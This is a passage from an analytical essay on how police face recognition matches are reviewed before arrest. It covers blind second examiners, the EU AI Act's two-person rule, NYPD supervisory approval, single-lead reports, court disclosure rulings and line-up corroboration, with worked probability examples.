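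Another method is to give the second examiner a line-up. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports experiments in which people compared a crime-scene fingerprint with several prints instead of only the suspect's. The line-ups neutralised the effect of case information on novices, and using them only at the verification stage also reduced incorrect matches. In the phone shop case, the second examiner might see the still of the robber beside six photographs in random order, one of Cole and five of lookalikes who could not have committed the robbery, perhaps because they were in prison that night.

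If the examiner picked one of the other five, the unit would know that the still was too poor or the faces too similar to support a match. An examiner guessing among the six would pick Cole one time in six. The line-up would need to include people who look as much like the robber as Cole does, or he would stand out. The examiner would also need to be free to choose nobody.

Requiring two people to accept a match increases the chance of rejecting the right person, because either reviewer can make that mistake. The untrained volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study recognised only 67 per cent of pairs that showed the same person. If two such reviewers worked independently and both had to accept the match, they would accept only 45 per cent of these pairs. Trained examiners should do better, but a police force that adopts blind review should expect to lose some true leads along with the false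 ones.

Examiners can also undo the benefit of blind review when they discuss a disagreement. If the second examiner rejects Cole and the first then talks the second into accepting him, the unit has only one independent opinion. Both examiners should record their answers before they talk. After the Mayfield case, the Inspector General recommended sending disputed fingerprints to new examiners for a full examination, because one examiner might otherwise persuade the other. The FBI kept its practice of discussing disagreements, but it now records them, and another examiner blind-checks any identification that results from the discussion.

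### The European Union's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for an unknown person's face in a database. Nobody using such a system may act on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority.

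"Separately" suggests that each person must make their own judgement, but the Act doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer. According to an introductory passage that guides the Act's interpretation, one of the two may be the system's operator, and automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough. So if an examiner picks Cole and a colleague sees that choice and confirms it, they could probably satisfy the rule. The log would show that two people agreed, but not whether the second would have chosen Cole without knowing the first one's choice.

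The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A country can therefore, through its own law, drop the second reviewer in policing, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed amendments in 2026 that moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

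## Supervisory approval in practice

If a colleague agrees that Cole could be the robber, the match goes to a supervisor, the last person in the unit who can stop it. The fourth premise of the police defence is that these reviews take place and that a supervisor can refuse a proposed match. Supervisors have that power under the NYPD's written procedure. Whether it protects Cole depends on what the supervisor does before approving the match, and on whether the detective can get Cole's name some other way.

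### What an approval can mean

A supervisor who approves a match may have compared the two faces again and formed an opinion. When everyone has followed the rules, only this kind of approval can catch a close lookalike.

Another supervisor might check only that the request had a permitted purpose, that nobody altered the picture, and that the peer review and background check took place. Under the current rules, this check would stop a match based on a photograph of Woody Harrelson, but not one based on a genuine still of a man who looks like Cole.

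An approval can also mean only that the supervisor accepts responsibility, as a manager does when signing an expense claim. This doesn't catch errors by itself, but the department then knows whom to question if the match turns out to be wrong, which may make the supervisor more careful.

Suppose 100 false matches reach the supervisor, and staff broke a rule in ten of them. A supervisor who checks only the procedure, and does so perfectly, stops those ten and lets the other 90 through. A supervisor who compares the faces and recognises only half of the false matches stops 50. In both cases the department can truthfully state that a supervisor reviewed every match, so the statement doesn't show what the supervisor checked. Approval was similarly ambiguous in the FBI's fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield, because the head of the unit agreed with it without doing a full examination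 of his own.

The NYPD's wording suggests that it wants the supervisor's opinion about the faces. In both of its documents the supervisor accepts or rejects the candidate, and its 2026 policy provides for a "difference of opinion", which would make little sense if the supervisor only checked paperwork. But neither document requires the supervisor to compare the faces before learning whom the examiner chose, or explains how to reach an opinion. A supervisor who reads the file, looks at the two pictures for a few seconds and agrees that the likeness is reasonable has arguably complied.

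### What the city's inspectors found

On 17 November 2026, New York's Department of Investigation published a study by its inspector general for the police of the NYPD's face recognition policy. *The Chief* reports that the study found the police had largely complied with the POST Act, the 2020 city law that requires them to publish their surveillance policies. It also found the weaknesses in training, oversight and record keeping mentioned earlier. Nadia Shihata, commissioner of the Department of Investigation, said there was "room for the NYPD to strengthen transparency and control" of the technology.

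The finding on compliance gives little support to the fourth premise, because the police can satisfy a disclosure law by publishing an accurate description of a review process, whether or not staff carry it out.

The more serious finding concerns the Intelligence Division, which runs its own face searches. According to *Biometrics* (2026), a post on the website of CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, the division ran about 8,700 searches without the supervisory review that NYPD policy requires. According to the same post, the Facial Identification Section performed about 26,000 face analyses in 2025.

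CaraComp describes the 8,700 unreviewed searches both as a third of the Intelligence Division's searches and as a third of all NYPD searches, which can't both be right. The number is a third of 26,000, but the other unit ran those searches. If it is also a third of the Intelligence Division's own searches, the division must have run about 26,000 too, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The two units' total would then be about 52,000, and the unreviewed searches would be a sixth of it. The figure is therefore too uncertain to support a rate for the whole department, but on either description the division skipped a required review thousands of times.

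If a share s of false matches never reaches the supervisor, and the supervisor refuses a share c of the rest, the review stops (1 − s) × c of all false matches. If supervisors do miss a third of the division's matches, including a third of the false ones, a supervisor who would refuse 60 per cent of false matches stops only 40 per cent. Better training can't help a supervisor stop false matches they never see.

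The number of wrong names that got through may still be small. Some of the 8,700 unreviewed searches may have produced no candidate, leaving a supervisor nothing to approve. If about a quarter produced a possible match, as requests to the Facial Identification Section did in 2019, there would be roughly 2,200 unreviewed matches, and some or most of those would be correct. An examiner may also have compared the faces even when no supervisor did, so CaraComp overstates the problem when it describes the computer's suggestion as going "straight to the case" without supervisory review.

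The workload may help explain why a supervisor would give a match only a quick look. If each of the 26,000 analyses was a separate request and a quarter of them produced a possible match, supervisors would have had about 26 matches to approve every working day. At the forensic examiners' average of 26 minutes per comparison, the day's matches would take more than 11 hours. One request can involve several analyses, so the real number of matches may be much lower. But a department that wants its supervisors to compare the faces afresh has to give them time to do so.

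City inspectors previously examined the policy in the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD’s Response to the POST Act* (2022), which covered face recognition among other surveillance tools. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*, the inspectors also concluded then that the police largely complied with the law, but said they could not audit the search process, partly because requests arrived in different ways and staff altered the pictures before searching. An auditor who has only the final report can't tell whether a supervisor approved a match to the original picture of the suspect or to an altered one.

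The police have not been receptive to this kind of advice. According to the Daily Dot, they rejected 14 of the inspector general's 15 recommendations about the surveillance law, including two on how the department used and audited face recognition. As of early December, they said they were reviewing the November 2026 study.

### Trevis Williams and the second unit

A detective can also avoid a refusal by asking someone else. The arrest of Trevis Williams is the clearest known example, though much of the public information about the search comes from the Legal Aid Society, which represented him.

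In that case, according to the Legal Aid Society, the Intelligence Division's Special Activities Unit produced a match within hours of the Facial Identification Section's no-match report. The detective credited the match to the Facial Identification Section in her DD5, the form on which NYPD detectives record each step of an investigation, but the lawyers traced it to the Special Activities Unit through the department's electronic case files.

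Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man police wanted, spent two days in custody on a charge of indecent exposure. His lawyer, Diane Akerman, told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them about evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. They eventually dropped it. Williams said he still thinks about how he might have had to register as a sex offender.

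A no-match report means that examiners found nobody convincing. It does not show that the specialists had cleared Williams, because they may never have considered him. Searching again is sometimes reasonable, for example with a sharper frame from the video.

When one unit finds no match, any name from a second unit's search of the same gallery is more likely to be wrong, because the wanted person is less likely to be in the gallery. For example, if 50 of the people wanted in 100 searches are in the gallery, the first unit might correctly name 40 of them and wrongly name someone in five of the other 50 searches. About 11 per cent of its 45 names would be wrong. It would report no match in the remaining 55 searches, and in 45 of those the wanted person wouldn't be in the gallery. If detectives took all 55 to a second unit with the same success rates, it would produce about eight right names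 and four or five wrong ones, so about 36 per cent of its names would be wrong.

Both of the second unit's numbers would probably be lower in practice, because the first search has already removed the easy cases and the most deceptive lookalikes. Still, a name found after a no-match report deserves more doubt than one from a first search. A different gallery might improve the odds by including the wanted person, but a larger one will also contain closer lookalikes.

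The Legal Aid Society (2025) argues in a press release that the Special Activities Unit's matches raise serious questions about where the unit gets its photographs. It also accuses the unit of failing to document its searches properly. If that is right, it may be impossible to determine who compared Williams's face with the video, or whether a supervisor approved the match. The inspectors' finding about missing reviews concerns the same division, which makes it less likely that his case was isolated, but it doesn't show that his match went unreviewed.

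The false attribution was itself harmful, because a sergeant or prosecutor who read in the case file that the specialist unit had produced the match might reasonably have assumed that its reviewers had approved it. Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) describes how the Legal Aid Society asked the inspector general to investigate. By December 2026, the Society's lawyers had counted seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years, although they don't attribute all seven to a second unit.

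A search by the fire department can also bypass the police unit's supervisors, who cannot refuse a match made in another agency. In the protest case mentioned earlier, the Legal Aid Society's lawyers say the fire department identified the suspect using driving licence photographs and Clearview AI, a face search engine that draws on pictures from the internet. The charge was a misdemeanour.

The NYPD could close much of this gap by attaching any no-match report to the case. Any later search would need approval from a supervisor who knew about the first result, and the new report would have to state which unit ran the search, which photographs it used and that the specialists had found no match. Detectives could still try a better photograph, but they couldn't present the second result as the first.

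### Green's case against oversight rules

Some critics think that better enforcement of such rules would address the wrong problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, others require that staff keep the discretion to overrule it, and the most demanding call for meaningful human involvement.

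Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they do overrule an algorithm, they often choose the wrong cases. Telling them to use their discretion doesn't help, because they can't reliably recognize the algorithm's errors.

His second objection is that if the oversight doesn't work, requiring it still makes a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can answer worries about errors by pointing to the person who checks for them. When something goes wrong, that person takes much of the blame that would otherwise fall on the officials who bought the software and the company that sold it.

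The NYPD's public statements fit this description fairly well. When asked about false positives, officials cited layers of human review, which describes the process but doesn't give an error rate.

On the first objection, Green's conclusion is too broad for face matching. Forensic examiners are far better than untrained people at telling strangers apart, and the fingerprint studies suggest that a second examiner who works blind would catch most false matches. His criticism applies much better to a supervisor who receives a finished match, knows that two colleagues support it and has a few minutes to decide whether to approve it.

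The second objection depends on what would happen without the rule. If the police would search faces anyway, even a weak review is better than none because it stops some errors. But if a city would ban the searches without the promise of review, then searches with review should be compared with a ban. A supervisor who catches a third of the false matches still misses the other two-thirds, which a ban would have prevented. A fair comparison also has to count the crimes that the searches helped to solve.

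Green proposes moving the main responsibility for oversight from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it for the decision and show evidence that its planned oversight would work. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. The NYPD, for example, would have to show that its supervisors reject false matches under realistic conditions before citing their review as a safeguard.

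New York's POST Act requires the NYPD to publish a draft policy and take public comments. In response to public objections, the NYPD removed a statement that its face recognition software doesn't use artificial intelligence or machine learning. But the law doesn't require the City Council to approve the policy, or the NYPD to prove that its reviews catch errors.

Defenders of supervisory approval can reply that the power to refuse is useful even if supervisors use it imperfectly. It takes little effort, and a supervisor may notice an eight-inch difference in height without being good at comparing faces. Recording each refusal and the reason for it would also create the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. The police would have to publish those records, which their current totals don't separate out, and outsiders would also need to know how many false matches supervisors had approved.

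This reply gives a convincing reason to keep the power, and Green's proposal allows for that, since he objects to relying on untested oversight. But it doesn't justify citing the power as an argument for the software until someone has tested that oversight.

### Making supervisors answer for accuracy

A supervisor's signature could still improve decisions by making the supervisor answerable for them. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using simulated flight tasks with an unreliable automated aid. They told some students they would have to justify their overall performance, and others the accuracy of their decisions. Other groups had to answer for a narrower part of the job, such as their response speed, or for nothing in particular.

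The students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy were less likely to miss events that the aid had failed to report, and less likely to follow its wrong recommendations. Accountability for other parts of the task didn't have the same effect.

This is a reason not to treat every signature as a safeguard. O'Neill's published figures covered requests, possible matches and arrests. A supervisor whose superiors care mainly about those numbers, or about how quickly detectives get an answer, has a reason to approve Cole as a match and little reason to study his jaw. A supervisor who is responsible only for correct paperwork will probably focus on that.

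Professionals may also be harder to influence than students. In an earlier experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they were accountable made no significant difference (*Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, 1998). However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people, so this doesn't prove that a police force could produce the same attitude by requiring a signature.

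The timing probably matters too. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to others. It helps if they don't know what their audience believes, and if the audience is well informed and wants to know how they reached the decision. People who have to justify a choice they have already made tend to defend it instead.

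An NYPD supervisor usually knows that the detective wants a name and that the examiner has already chosen one. The department could offset this pressure to approve by telling supervisors in advance that outside examiners will review a random sample of their decisions. Supervisors would write down which features persuaded them, and the outside examiners would judge that reasoning without waiting for an arrest or a complaint. The sample would have to include refusals, because supervisors held accountable only for wrong approvals could avoid blame by refusing nearly every match.

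## Passing a single lead to the detective

If the supervisor approves the match in the phone shop case, the detective receives one name, Daniel Cole. The fifth premise of the police defence is that passing on one lead, instead of the whole candidate list, limits the harm an error can do. This practice protects the other people on the list, because the detective never hears of them. Whether it protects Cole depends on how she interprets a report that names nobody else.

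### What a unit can send

The face recognition unit could send the detective every face the software returned, instead of a single lead. In New York that would mean 200 or more faces per search, according to a 2019 affidavit by the researcher Clare Garvie, published by the NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers.

One compromise is to give officers a short list. In POGO's *Facial Recognition Surveillance Doesn't Necessarily Make You Safer*, the former homicide detective Jim Trainum describes a program that one department's analyst built for officers in the field. It always returned five faces, even when the closest was a poor likeness, and left out the software's confidence percentages.

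A unit can also send a graded opinion, which states how strongly the comparison supports the match. SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, wants examiners to use a standardised scale for this. A grade can accompany a single name or a list. Alternatively, the unit can report no match.

### The case for one name

Detectives are poorly placed to choose among the lookalikes because they usually have no training in comparing faces and rarely do it. A 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, reported in Fitzgerald's *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (2026), suggests that frequency matters. In the study, 150 novices got 19 per cent of face comparisons wrong. Among 99 professional reviewers, the error rate was 24 per cent for those who did up to ten comparisons a day, 18 per cent for those who did 11 to 50, and 10 per cent for those who did more than 50. The busiest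 reviewers may have been better to begin with, but a detective who sees a candidate list once a month is unlikely to beat a specialist.

Sending one name also means that police look into far fewer innocent people. If the NYPD had sent the names of ten different people for each of its 2,510 possible matches in 2019, detectives would have received 25,100 names, and at least 22,590 of them would have been wrong. Each wrong name could have led to a records check or a police visit.

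The third advantage is that one unit answers for the choice. Joseph Courtesis, who used to run the NYPD centre that includes the Facial Identification Section, said in an interview with the face recognition company Innovatrics (*Former NYPD inspector Joseph Courtesis*) that the department chose not to give the technology to every officer. Keeping it in a small unit let the department govern all the searches under one policy. If detectives chose for themselves, a wrong pick would be one officer's private judgement, and nobody could find a pattern in such mistakes.

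These are good reasons for having specialists make the choice. They don't explain why the specialists should keep their doubts to themselves.

### What the detective does not see

A detective who receives ten different faces knows that at least nine are not the robber's, so she has to look for a reason to prefer one. When she receives only Cole's, the page has no reminder that he was just the best match among a group of strangers. Courtesis made a similar point about modern software, saying that a lead should never be "too suggestive" and that newer algorithms are more likely than old ones to find a lookalike in a large collection of photographs.

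The detective also doesn't learn about the runners-up. The examiner may have hesitated between Cole and another man and chosen Cole because his jaw was a slightly closer match. Whether or not she finds an alibi for Cole, the detective won't know that another man fits the picture about as well.

She also doesn't learn that the software ranked Cole third. A low rank doesn't prove that a match is false, but it means the software rated other photographs as more similar. Garvie's affidavit describes a person whom police investigated and eventually charged after the software ranked them 319th.

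The detective submitted the still, so she can see that it is blurred, but she may not realise how much the cap affects the comparison. She also can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed.

Without these details, police can easily treat "the best of this list" as "the suspect". In the murder case *State v. Tybear Miles* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2026), for example, an informant gave Jersey City police the Instagram account of a man in a street video, and an officer ran a face search with the profile photograph. The officer wrote in his report that the search "revealed a positive match" for Miles. The prosecution later handed over two lists of ten results. Miles was eighth on one list, and five photographs of him were the first five results on the other.

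The second list is much better evidence than the first that the account belonged to Miles, but the words "positive match" would describe either. The officer ran this search himself, so it was he, rather than a specialist unit, who left out that information by reducing the results to one name.

### The same report with different odds

Even if the report described the comparison perfectly, the detective would still need to know how often people like the robber are in the gallery. Suppose, for illustration, that when the culprit is in the gallery, the unit sends the right name in 70 per cent of searches, a wrong name in 5 per cent and no name in the rest. When he is not in the gallery, it sends a wrong name in 10 per cent.

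| Per 1,000 searches | Culprit in the gallery in 600 | Culprit in the gallery in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Right leads | 420 | 140 |
| Wrong leads, culprit in the gallery | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong leads, culprit not in the gallery | 40 | 80 |
| All leads | 490 | 230 |
| Share of leads that are wrong | 14% | 39% |

The examiners are equally skilled in both columns, and the report on the detective's desk looks the same. But in the first column about one lead in seven names the wrong person, and in the second it is two in five. If g is the share of searches in which the culprit is in the gallery, the share of leads that are wrong is

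(0.05g + 0.10(1 − g)) ÷ (0.75g + 0.10(1 − g)).

As g falls towards zero, this share rises to 100 per cent, because the only leads left are strangers.

The value of g probably varies a lot between kinds of cases. The NYPD's gallery contains arrest and parole photographs, so it is more likely to include a man who robs shops in Queens every few months than a first offender or a visitor from another state. The detective may know something relevant. If the shop assistant heard the robber ask for directions to the subway, for example, he may not be local, and the detective should trust the lead less. But she will only do so if somebody has told her that it matters whether he is local.

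The missing figure can't be worked out from the NYPD's published totals. Biometric Update reports that 26 per cent of requests produced a possible match in 2018. With the error rates in the example, that would mean the culprit was in the gallery in about a quarter of searches and a third of the leads were wrong. If the unit sent wrong names in only 1 and 2 per cent of searches, about 6 per cent of leads would be wrong at the same lead rate.

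Nobody outside the police can say which is closer to the truth. In Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University's law school says the technology has had no independent, real-world testing as police typically use it, with surveillance images and officers who pick one candidate from a list.

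### Warnings on match reports

The detective does get the NYPD's standard warning that a match is not probable cause. The Michigan State Police print a similar warning in capital letters at the top of their reports, according to Garvie (2023). The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for examiners, proposed much the same wording in a draft that was open for comment until May 2026. The draft, as quoted by Fitzgerald, describes the result as "not a positive identification".

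These warnings are accurate, and they include an instruction not to arrest anyone on the match alone. But because the same words appear on every report, they give the detective no reason to doubt Cole more than the last person the unit named. A detective whose previous five leads turned out well may start to treat the warnings as a formality.

Detroit's form is more informative. The December 2023 version, attached to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, warns that errors increase as the picture gets worse and that any result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photograph in the database. That is the danger in the phone shop case, though the form doesn't state how often it arises. The form has a box for the number of images the search produced, so a detective could learn that Cole came from a list of 200, but no box for his rank, his score or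 a reviewer's doubts.

There is little evidence that warnings change what detectives do. Louisiana police obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid based only on a false match, according to the ACLU. Their agency had signed a contract with the software company acknowledging that officers had to verify the software's results. Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail. In an Indiana case, a detective wrote in support of a warrant that he had used the software "to positively identify the female suspect", which the standard warning rules out. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* includes two arrests from the summer of 2025, when such warnings had been common for years.

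These cases show that a warning can fail, but not how often, because a detective who reads the notice and drops a bad lead doesn't end up in a lawsuit. An experiment could measure this by giving detectives the same case file with different versions of the report and recording what they did next, but none seems to have been published. In the experiments on automation bias, telling people to ignore the software's labels or percentages helped little, though those people were comparing faces rather than deciding what to do about a name.

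Detroit's recent numbers are also of little use for measuring the effect of a longer warning. In 2025, the first full year after the settlement, Detroit police ran nine searches and obtained one lead, according to BridgeDetroit, compared with 27 searches and 15 possible matches in 2024. Officers may have become more cautious, but the city also adopted stricter rules on searches and arrests, and nine searches are too few to separate the warning's effect from everything else.

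### What the defence can obtain

If the detective arrests Cole, Cole's lawyer will have a strong reason to seek the other candidates from the face search. New Jersey's courts have gone furthest in deciding whether defense lawyers may see them. The leading case, *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (Superior Court, Appellate Division, 2023), involved the NYPD's own facial recognition unit.

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with a pistol. A state intelligence centre searched with a still from the security video, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent all the footage to the NYPD's Facial Identification Section. Someone there took a new still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him out of sets of photographs.

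Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the software's name, source code and error rates, the original and edited probe images, the candidate list with its scores, details of the database, and the examiner's notes and qualifications. The prosecution handed over the NYPD's report, the stills, the first ten candidates for each still with their scores, and some handwritten notes. Many of the results contained two sets of candidates for the same picture, which suggested to the court that the unit had used more than one database or program. The New Jersey detectives had received only one name. The NYPD had evidently kept the other records, so it could have sent the detectives a fuller account with little extra work.

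The trial judge refused the other items, partly because the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph that resembles" the still. The judge thought the witnesses had supplied the grounds for arrest. This reasoning uses the claim that a match is only a lead to justify not examining the match. If courts generally accepted it, the police could reassure the public that a match is never evidence, then use the same claim to avoid disclosing the match's weaknesses to the defence.

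The appeal court disagreed and ordered the prosecution to produce everything on the list. It reasoned that if the match was wrong, the witnesses had been choosing from photographs that didn't include the robber, and that the other candidates might point to someone else. The court treated the NYPD as part of the prosecution team, so New Jersey prosecutors could not simply tell Arteaga to ask New York for the records. It still allowed the witnesses' identifications as evidence.

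After Arteaga won, prosecutors said they could not supply the details because the match had been made in another state, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). By then he had been in custody for nearly four years.

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule in the Miles case. It rejected the 13 items as a fixed checklist but held unanimously that the prosecution must identify the tools it used, including the software, its known error rates, the database and the operator. The prosecution must also disclose how it used them, including the probe image, any edited copies and the photographs the search returned. The court expects these disclosures to be the minimum in most cases. It put off the question of source code until Miles can show a particular need for it.

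That seems a sensible limit. A lawyer can do more with the fact that Miles ranked eighth on one list than with thousands of lines of code, and even the state's Attorney General accepted that police should disclose the image they searched with and the matches they found. The ruling also showed that a right to see the list is little use if nobody has kept it properly. The state police had no record of the search, and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from.

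Elsewhere there is little law on police face recognition. *Witness-Washing* (2025), a law review article, counts three appellate decisions in the 24 years since police first used it, none of which assessed its reliability. Some courts have penalised failures to disclose its use. In Ohio, a face recognition search returned several possible matches, including Qeyeon Tolbert, and police did not mention the search when they applied for a warrant to search his home. A trial judge excluded what they found there, including the alleged murder weapon, and prosecutors appealed (Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*). The Major Cities Chiefs Association has recommended since 2021 that police disclose their use of the technology to defendants (Biometric Update's *Disclose facial recognition in discovery, no live biometric surveillance*).

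However, disclosure comes too late to prevent a wrongful arrest. Examiners may be more careful if they expect a hostile expert to read their notes, but the detective needs to know about their doubts before she acts.

### One name with the doubts attached

A unit can send one name and still tell the detective how far to trust it, most simply by grading the match. The *Standard Guide for Image Comparison Conclusions/Opinions* (2022), a draft from the US forensic standards body OSAC, sets out categories of opinion for comparing faces and other things in images, without numerical probabilities.

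A grade could help the detective judge how far to trust a lead. Of the 230 leads in the second column of the table, 90 were wrong. Suppose the examiners had graded 110 of the leads as strong, ten of them wrong, and 120 as weak, 80 of them wrong. A strong lead would then have a 9 per cent chance of being wrong and a weak lead a 67 per cent chance, instead of 39 per cent for both. Real examiners may not sort their leads so well, but the forensic examiners tested by Phillips and colleagues rarely gave their highest rating to a false match, which suggests that their confidence is a useful guide to whether a match is correct.

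Detectives could also misread a grade of "strong support" as meaning that the unit had identified the robber. The unit should therefore tell them how often leads with each grade have proved wrong, once it has measured this. The software's score is a poor substitute, because a detective could easily mistake a figure such as "96.03%", an example from Garvie's affidavit, for the probability that Cole is guilty.

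The report should also mention close alternatives without naming them. If the examiner couldn't rule out two other men, the detective learns that there were two and can go back to the unit if Cole has an alibi. The other men stay out of the investigation until there is a reason to look at them.

Specific doubts are likely to help the detective more than a general warning. Courtesis said the aim of checking a lead should be to rule it out and try to prove the algorithm wrong, and the examiner knows best where to start. A report on Cole might read: "The comparison gives weak support for a match. The cap hides the forehead and the camera is above eye level. One of two examiners found the comparison inconclusive. Two other candidates could not be excluded. The software would have returned lookalikes even if the robber has never been arrested here. Check Cole's height against the door frame in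 the video."

The lead report takes a few minutes to write, and the doubts it records should accompany the name when the detective passes it on. Detroit already requires officers to attach the report to any request for a warrant against the person it names, and to give it to prosecutors if they bring charges. The unit can keep the complete candidate list, with ranks and scores, on file for the defence.

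## Corroboration before an arrest

The detective in the phone shop case now has Daniel Cole's name and a notice that the match alone does not justify arresting him. The last premise of the police defence is that she will test the lead with independent evidence before arresting anyone. If detectives always did this, an innocent person who was falsely matched would usually face no more than some questions about where he was that day.

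### What counts as independent evidence

US police need probable cause to arrest someone, which means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. This is more than a hunch but far less than the proof a jury needs to convict, and the courts have not set a percentage for it. If a detective asks for a warrant, a judge decides whether there is probable cause, mostly from the detective's written account of the evidence.

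Corroboration must link Cole to the robbery independently of the face match. Excluding everything the detective learned because of the match would leave almost nothing, since she had never heard of Cole before it. A more useful test is whether the same evidence would probably have turned up if Cole were an innocent lookalike. A stolen phone in his flat passes the test, since innocent lookalikes rarely have one. His holiday photographs fail because, although he may look a lot like the robber in them, any lookalike would too.

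The strength of a piece of evidence can be written as a ratio:

chance of finding it if Cole is the robber ÷ chance of finding it if Cole is an innocent lookalike.

Multiplying the odds that Cole is the robber by this ratio gives the new odds. The bottom half of the ratio should be based on innocent lookalikes, not ordinary strangers. Suppose the shop assistant described a thin, bearded man of about thirty, and one man in 20 fits that description. If Cole had been picked at random, fitting it would multiply the odds by 20. But the software chose him because he looks like the robber, and perhaps half of the innocent lookalikes it returns also fit the description, so the match only doubles the odds.

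Even physical evidence can lose some of its independence from the face match. If the detective finds a fingerprint on the shop counter and tells the fingerprint examiner about the face match, the examiner may need less evidence to conclude that the print is Cole's. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, describe a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which examiners who lower their threshold for a match because of irrelevant case information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

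The best corroboration is also hard to get at this stage. US police generally need a warrant, and therefore probable cause, to search Cole's flat or obtain his phone's location records. Without a warrant, the detective can check his height against the door frame in the video, ask his employer whether he was at work, and ask Cole himself. These checks are better at clearing him than at implicating him, but the police defence depends on her clearing a man who was wrongly matched.

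### Why a line-up adds less than it seems

The quickest way to get more evidence is to show the shop assistant a photo line-up, usually six photographs in the United States. One is of Cole and the others are fillers, people the police know to be innocent. According to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, a line-up is fair if someone with no memory of the culprit could not tell the suspect from the fillers. Good fillers protect an innocent suspect because a witness who is guessing will often pick one of them instead.

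A face search undermines this protection. The software found Cole by searching a whole gallery for someone who looked like the robber, whereas an officer chose the fillers because they fit a description or looked roughly like Cole. Someone who had never seen the robber couldn't tell which of the six was the suspect, so the line-up would count as fair. But the shop assistant did see the robber, and she will be drawn to Cole even if she remembers the robber accurately.

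Argueta and colleagues tested this on 104 people at the University of Notre Dame. Each participant studied a photograph of a "culprit", sorted other pictures of him from pictures of similar men, took a one-minute break and then viewed a line-up of six photographs, one at a time. Some line-ups contained another photograph of the culprit. In the rest, the researchers replaced him with the top-ranked lookalike from a search of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. The other five photographs stayed the same.

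Participants picked the innocent lookalike in 8.2 per cent of line-ups when he came from the smallest gallery, 8.7 per cent when he came from the middle one and 20.2 per cent when he came from the largest. When he came from the largest, they picked each filler only about 8.5 per cent of the time on average. Lookalikes from the largest gallery resembled the culprit much more closely than the others did, by the software's measure, but they didn't resemble the fillers any more or less, so an officer looking over the six photographs would have had no reason to think anything was wrong.

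When the culprit was in the line-up, participants picked him about 55 per cent of the time. A witness's choice therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by about 6.7 if the suspect came from the smallest gallery, but only about 2.7 if he came from the largest. The earlier example, in which a unit sends out 230 leads, 140 right and 90 wrong, shows what this means for arrests. The last row assumes, for illustration, that police can find independent evidence, such as a stolen phone, against 60 per cent of the guilty people and 2 per cent of the innocent ones.

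| Police arrest if they have | Guilty people arrested | Innocent people arrested | Share of arrests that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The match alone | 140 | 90 | 39% |
| The match and a line-up choice, at the smallest gallery's error rate | 77 | 7 | 9% |
| The match and a line-up choice, at the largest gallery's error rate | 77 | 18 | 19% |
| The match and independent evidence | 84 | 2 | 2% |

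A line-up does help, but with a larger gallery it would allow more than twice as many wrong arrests as its performance with a small gallery suggests.

These figures are rough. The 20.2 per cent is 21 choices out of 104, and the researchers used only eight culprits, all Black men. One group of people saw lookalikes from the largest gallery, and a different group saw line-ups containing the culprit. Participants had also just studied several clear photographs, while a shop assistant may have had only a few frightened seconds, so real witnesses might recognise the culprit less often. But police galleries can be far larger. The one in Robert Williams's case held about 49 million photographs.

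In police work, an examiner would choose from the list of candidates rather than take the top one. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because the top candidates all look more like the culprit when the gallery is larger.

They also report that larger galleries made people more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is thin. When participants picked anyone from a line-up without the culprit, their average confidence was 5.8 out of 10 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. Only the difference between the middle and the largest was statistically significant. Average confidence was 7.5 when the culprit was present, so a witness's hesitation is still a useful warning that the identification may be wrong.

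Police can already stop a suspect from standing out in an ordinary line-up, for example by covering a scar or adding a copy of it to every filler. *Unfair Lineups Make Witnesses More Likely to Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects* reports an experiment with 8,925 people. When nothing stopped a distinctive suspect from standing out, participants were more willing to pick that suspect and worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. But an officer can't cover up what makes Cole stand out, because it is his whole face, and he stands out only to someone who remembers the robber.

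### Known wrongful arrests

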